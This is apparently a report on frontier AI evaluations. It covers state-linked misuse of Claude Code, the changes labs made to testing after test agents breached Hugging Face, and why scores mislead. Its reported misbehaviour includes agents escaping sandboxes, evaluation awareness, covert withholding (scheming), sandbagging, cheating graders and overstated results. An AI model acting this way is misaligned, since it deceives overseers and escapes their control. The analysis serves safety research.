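None of the three testers had monitoring that caught the first attack as it happened.

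### Misuse by people

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. The model's output sometimes overstated its results or listed passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

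The degree of automation was higher than people would have expected from test scores at the time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after it discovered the campaign, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with 80% reliability. But the attackers did not need a model that could work reliably for days without help, because they could correct its mistakes at the main decisions and tolerate failure against most of their targets.

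Other reports from 2025 describe less dramatic changes. In October, OpenAI said attackers were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. Newer models have since surpassed those used in all these cases.

Developers' threat reports cover only the misuse that developers detect on their own services. A careful attacker may look like an ordinary security tester, and someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that outsiders train other models on Claude's answers on an industrial scale. Such training can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and Anthropic would not see misuse of the copy. The number of reported cases can also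 rise because a company searches more thoroughly, even if misuse stays the same.

### Flaws found in software in use

Defensive work provides better evidence than most attacks because the owner of the software can check each flaw. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for flaws in Firefox throughout 2026. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results.

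This is good evidence of progress because the newer model had a harder job, but it is less precise than a controlled test. Grinstead did not define his measure, and the two searches may have differed in cost or in the code they covered. His statement was also part of Anthropic's launch of the model.

GPT-6 Cyber's finds in Firefox showed that a search by one model can miss many flaws. Anthropic also reports that, of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found at one unnamed security firm, one in six had been missed by every other leading model. At least one other model had found each of the rest, so withholding Mythos 5.2 would not have stopped an attacker with access to the other models from finding most of these flaws.

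CSIS reports that autonomous systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

### Why biology has no comparable record

There is little public evidence that an AI model has helped anyone cause biological harm. This is some evidence against the most extreme fears, because if chatbots had made many amateurs capable of an attack, one would expect signs of it by now. It is much weaker evidence against a small chance of a terrible attack. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of three years without an attack would be 86% (0.95³). Even if the risk were 20% a year, that chance would be about half.

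Failed attempts are also harder to detect in biology. The attack on Hugging Face left thousands of logged events, while someone who asks a model about virology and then gives up in a laboratory may leave nothing suspicious, because their questions may be the same as a student's. Governments and companies that detect an attempt have reasons to keep it secret, since the details could help someone else.

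A hacker can try out a new model on the day of its release, but a biological project may take months or years. So the public record may not yet reflect what people could do with the models of 2026.

Testers learned about cybersecurity risk by watching for accidents, but they cannot do the same for biological risk because an agent without laboratory equipment cannot carry out an experiment by mistake. Question tests and laboratory trials will probably remain the main evidence about biological risk, despite their weaknesses.

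### How the incidents changed testing

Within about an hour of the alarm, AISI stopped the affected tests, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It then began building finer controls on internet access for its cyber ranges, like those its other tests already had. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It is also checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

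On 1 October, AISI published an update on its new security measures and the remaining work. Its Zero Energy results include GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had resumed testing the latest models on cyber ranges by November.

Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July. It also temporarily stopped many other tests that gave models internet access, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It introduced live monitoring for web-search tests that still needed a connection. Outside partners now have to meet Anthropic's requirements before they can test unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic also gave METR access to staff and transcripts for an investigation, which Anthropic said would initially last eight weeks.

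OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and now monitors the written reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company improved its monitors after studying that incident, so they may be worse at catching new kinds of behaviour.

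### Realism and containment

Testers allow internet access and switch off safeguards to find out what a capable attacker could achieve, but this can make a test more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

Limiting a model's internet access is a compromise, but it is not always secure. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant only to supply software packages. A simulated internet protects outsiders better, but a model may notice that it is artificial and behave differently.

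How much internet access an agent should have depends on what the test measures. To test whether an agent can exploit a program, testers can supply the program and keep the agent offline, as OpenAI now does with ExploitGym. Live access is easier to justify when the test measures the ability to search. Even then, testers can record web pages in advance or let the agent read pages without sending anything, although the second option works only if the restriction holds.

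Containment also has to begin before the final tests. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and earlier versions of it had misbehaved during training. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thought earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but doubted that anyone could reliably contain a system much smarter than its designers.

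## What can make a score misleading

A test's setup can affect the result as much as the choice of model. OpenAI found this when its models behaved much worse during ExploitGym than with ChatGPT's software. Problems with a test can hide what a model can do, or make it look more skilled or better behaved than it is.

| Problem | Usual effect | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Capability score too low | Try better tools and instructions, or train the model further |
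| Refusals | Too low if they count as failures, too high if they count as successes | Test a version that does not refuse |
| Leaked questions | Too high | Compare with new questions |
| Faulty grading | Either direction | Have experts regrade a sample |
| Few attempts | Either direction by chance, and too low for an attacker who can retry | Run more attempts and report the uncertainty |
| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour looks safer than it is | Compare with behaviour in ordinary use |
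| Sandbagging | Too low | Train the model further on similar tasks |

### Weak elicitation

If testers give a model poor instructions or tools, it will score lower than it could. Someone else may later find a better method, so a low score is safe to rely on only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

The error can be large enough to change a decision. In AISI's 2024 comparison, a better harness raised programming scores by almost 40%. A gain of that size would raise a score of 40% to about 56%, so a company that used the basic harness and a cutoff of 50% would wrongly conclude that the model was below the cutoff. To allow for such a gain, the company would have to treat any score above about 36% (50/1.4) as possibly reaching the cutoff.

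SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology on the ABC-Bench tasks but sometimes lost marks through simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a Python program with the wrong indentation. Such mistakes matter if the agent has to work alone, but a person using the model could correct the indentation in seconds, so the score understates how much the model could help that person. The human experts' slips were corrected before grading, so comparing their scores with a model's is fair only if the model's slips are corrected too.

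SecureBio ran every model in the same standard harness, which is a sensible way to compare models but probably does not produce each model's best performance.

### Refusals

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 35, answers 45 correctly and gets the other 20 wrong. Then

raw score = 45/100 = 45%

refusal-corrected score = 45/(100 − 35) = 45/65 ≈ 69%

The model's true ability could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to 80%, if it would have got them all right. The refusal-corrected score assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That assumption is doubtful because models refuse some topics more than others, and a model may know more or less about those topics than about the rest.

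GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions in SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. GPT-5.5 refused almost none and scored 64.7%, below GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score. But the two models did not answer the same questions. Suppose GPT-5.4 scored 69% on the questions it answered, while GPT-5.5 scored 72% on those questions and 51% on the rest. GPT-5.5's overall score would be about 65%, so it would appear to be four points behind even though it did better on the questions both models answered. These figures for the separate groups of questions are invented, but testers can easily calculate the real ones by comparing models only on the questions both answered.

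How refusals are counted can also change a model's ranking on World Class Biology. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, ten points more than GPT-5.5, but it refused about 16% of the test. Counting those refusals as failures would lower its score to about 53%, level with GPT-5.5.

The worst case in SecureBio's data is Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole test. If a model refused 90 of 100 questions and got eight of the other ten right, its raw score would be 8% and its refusal-corrected score 80%, but the share of all 100 it could answer correctly might be anywhere from 8% to 98%. SecureBio's charts mark models that refused more than a quarter of a test, with a separate warning for those that refused more than 90%.

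A model may also refuse a task and still give part of the answer. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at the Screening Evasion task in ABC-Bench, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In the planning task of ABLE, the protein-design test, it said in every run that it was refusing, but often then suggested an alternative plan that met many of the original task's criteria.

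SecureBio's refusal-corrected score leaves out every run with a refusal statement, which left no runs to score on that planning task. The raw score includes marks the model earned after refusing, so it better reflects what a user would receive. In the example with 100 questions, if ten of the 35 refusals contained a correct answer, the user would get 55 correct answers, but a tester who gave every refusal zero would report only 45.

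### Leaked questions

Leaked questions raise a model's score, whether the answers were in its training data or it finds them online during the test. The human baseline stays the same, so the model can appear to overtake experts sooner than it does.

Leaks help weak models most. If a model's true ability is a, and it has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the questions, its expected score is

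score = a + c(1 − a)

If a fifth of a test's questions have leaked and models answer all of those correctly, a model that should score 20% gets 36%, and one that should score 80% gets 84%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48.

Testers can estimate the leak by writing new questions of the same kind. If a model scores 70% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, the formula gives a leaked share of 40%. But the new questions might be harder. Testers can check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If it also does worse on the new set, difficulty explains at least part of the difference.

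### Faulty grading

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. If it makes both kinds of mistake, weak models will look better than they are and strong models worse.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), one that answers 10% correctly would score 18%, and one that answers 50% correctly would score 50%. Testers who checked the grader only on the 50% model might miss the problem, because the grader's mistakes would cancel out.

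Impossible tasks always lower the score. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, or 39%, but thezvi notes that some of them have no solution. If 100 of the tasks were impossible, the model would have solved 44% of the rest.

A model can raise its score by cheating if the grader does not detect it. How evaluators count cheating can also affect the score more than the model's ability does, as it did in METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

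### Too few attempts

A score based on a small number of attempts is uncertain, but not systematically too high or too low. When testers try several settings and report the best result, the score tends to be too high.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whichever of five harnesses it uses. The standard error of each score is about seven points (√(0.5 × 0.5/50)). The best of five such scores will average about 1.16 standard errors, or roughly eight points, above the true value. Testers who report the best score would report about 58% and might credit the winning harness with an improvement that was due to luck.

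This conflicts with good elicitation, which requires testers to try many settings. Testers can resolve this conflict by choosing the harness on practice tasks and then using it on tasks they have set aside.

Few attempts also make rare events easy to miss, although a company that serves millions of requests would see them often.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would elsewhere. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will break rules or deceive someone. A model that recognises a test can still do its best on a biology question.

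Anthropic has reported for more than a year that its models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* described tests in which Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness about 13% of the time, far more than earlier models. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity that seemed to represent suspicion, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results.

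The following month, Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit serious crimes, including blackmail. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's output often stated that it was in a test. The scenarios were variations on only three stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognize the test even when its output did not mention it, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

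Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not reliably measure its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such comments than for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. A separate examination of the model's internal activity suggested unstated awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures are similar by coincidence, since the first is a relative increase in comments and the second is a share of transcripts.

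Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 commented on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and the rise continued with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of how its staff use the models, outside tests and studies of the models' internal activity.

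The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, testers will measure a rate of 7.4%, which is somewhat too low. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, they will measure 1.9%, which is far too low.

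Mythos 5.2 did better than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's weakened sandbox (3.1%, compared with 21%), and suspicion could explain some of the improvement. But Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often in Anthropic's testing and still had a rate of only 3.3%, which suggests that a model can do well here without unusual suspicion. The comparison is not conclusive, because Opus 5.5 may have been suspicious without saying so.

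### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. It is harder to correct for than refusals. Testers can leave refused questions out of the score, but a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an ordinary mistake and be counted as one.

Researchers have measured related behaviour better than they have measured sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with Apollo Research, for "covert actions", which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. o3 took such actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After OpenAI trained versions of both models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

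These figures show that some models will withhold information in situations designed to provoke it, but they do not measure how often a model underperforms on a virology test. OpenAI also warned that the trained models might have become better at recognising tests, so part of the thirtyfold fall could be due to models behaving better only when they recognise a test.

The suspicion that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests has weaker support, because it rests on uneven scores that have a simpler explanation. Testers could investigate by briefly training a copy of the model on similar harmless questions. A large jump in its score after so little training would suggest that the model already had the ability, and had either held back or been tested in a way that didn't bring it out. In both cases the original score would have been too low, so a company could decide on safeguards without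 knowing which explanation was right.

### Time, computing and safeguards

Outside testers often lack the access they need to avoid these errors. SecureBio had only a week for all its work with GPT-5.5. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the model's safeguards, and said it was therefore uncertain how robust those safeguards were.

A week is especially short for testing agents. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days for AISI's Zero Energy range, so an evaluator who could run only one copy at a time would finish three runs in a week. Running many copies at once would solve this, but developers often set rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, and a low limit has much the same effect as a shorter testing period.

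Testers also need to know which safeguards are on. OpenAI says some outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards to measure underlying ability, and that the results do not show how its public models ordinarily behave. Tests with the safeguards on are better for estimating what an ordinary user could get from the model. Tests with lowered safeguards are still needed because someone might steal the model or find a way around its filters.

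Comparing two models can mislead if only one of them was tested with safety filters. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 requests, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful requests than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.4 had OpenAI's safety filters on during its test, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without them. SecureBio therefore drew no firm conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests after release.

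The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but later training can make a model better or worse. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the released one, so METR's results may be too high for the public model. Part of METR's assessment also repeated Anthropic's report of the model's performance on research tasks, which is useful but not an independent test.

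### OpenAI's embedded assessments

One solution is to let outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It is offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

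The assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them. They include no new tests of hacking or virology, but they could help outsiders judge whether a model's good behaviour in tests is genuine.

| Assessor | Task | Announced length | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI chooses which staff the team can interview |
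| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own tests missed | – | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity during training and help to correct faults | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

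Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can check.

Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumours but also gives OpenAI some control over what readers learn from its staff. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which limits that control, though readers may not learn what the employee said.

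METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Critics say none of this amounts to employee-level access. According to thezvi, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people and will mostly stay for a short time. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had watched outsiders negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman's promise should already have given them.

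Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessment team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Mother Jones compares this with METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

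OpenAI says it developed the arrangements with the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard for such work yet. It calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments. thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise, but welcomes the work and considers the four organisations good choices.

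How much the missing access matters depends on the job. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests from the tests themselves, their results and some conversations with the people who wrote them. A dangerous-capability test mainly needs a model without safeguards, enough computing power and several weeks. But an assessor investigating whether managers ignored a warning needs internal messages and the freedom to choose whom to interview. Investigating the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach would require this kind of access. The agreements therefore seem useful for the tasks they name, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

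### Can evaluators be independent?

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason not to annoy the company. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of influence. But access may matter more to METR than a fee would, since it could not do most of this work without it.

Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Its assessment looks to him much like contract work. Such work may well produce safer models, but the published findings deserve less weight than an audit.

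Complete separation would have drawbacks too. Outsiders who can use only released models cannot see how a model behaved during training, test it without its filters or find a problem before release. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast depended on data about unreleased systems. Sam McCandlish, defending Anthropic's redactions in the statement published by ETV Bharat, also argued that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. He said METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

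METR used that freedom in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research and wrote that the account did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of faults in the staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access for a much larger assessment later that year, so public criticism did not end the relationship, at least in this case. It is harder to know whether evaluators soften other criticisms, because the original versions would never be published.

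Even in that larger assessment, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In return, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

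This is a good rule because it stops a company from quietly removing the basis for a conclusion. But Infobae reports that METR accepts that the public still has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

### Do companies act on the findings?

A good outside test reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on these tests. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about leading models, of which 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the companies' own standards.

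The researchers judged 179 of the 211 to involve significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was something like a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the outside finding.

That is a strict definition, so the study does not show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. A developer may fix a problem quietly, or mention the fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies do sometimes report acting on outside tests, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes security improvements that came from government testing. The public evidence does not show how many findings companies acted on privately. If they did so for half of the 154 findings in that 86%, the share with some response would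 rise from 14% to 57%.

The definition could also be too lenient, because a documented safeguard may not work. SecureBio still had access to GPT-6.2 Astra when OpenAI repaired the model's refusals, so it could confirm that the repair worked.

The Belfer Center documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding government action. It compares this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have more formal powers. It recommends formal procedures for giving evaluators access, requiring companies to respond, and checking that their fixes work. These procedures would make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill, but the developer would still know far more about its models than the evaluators do.
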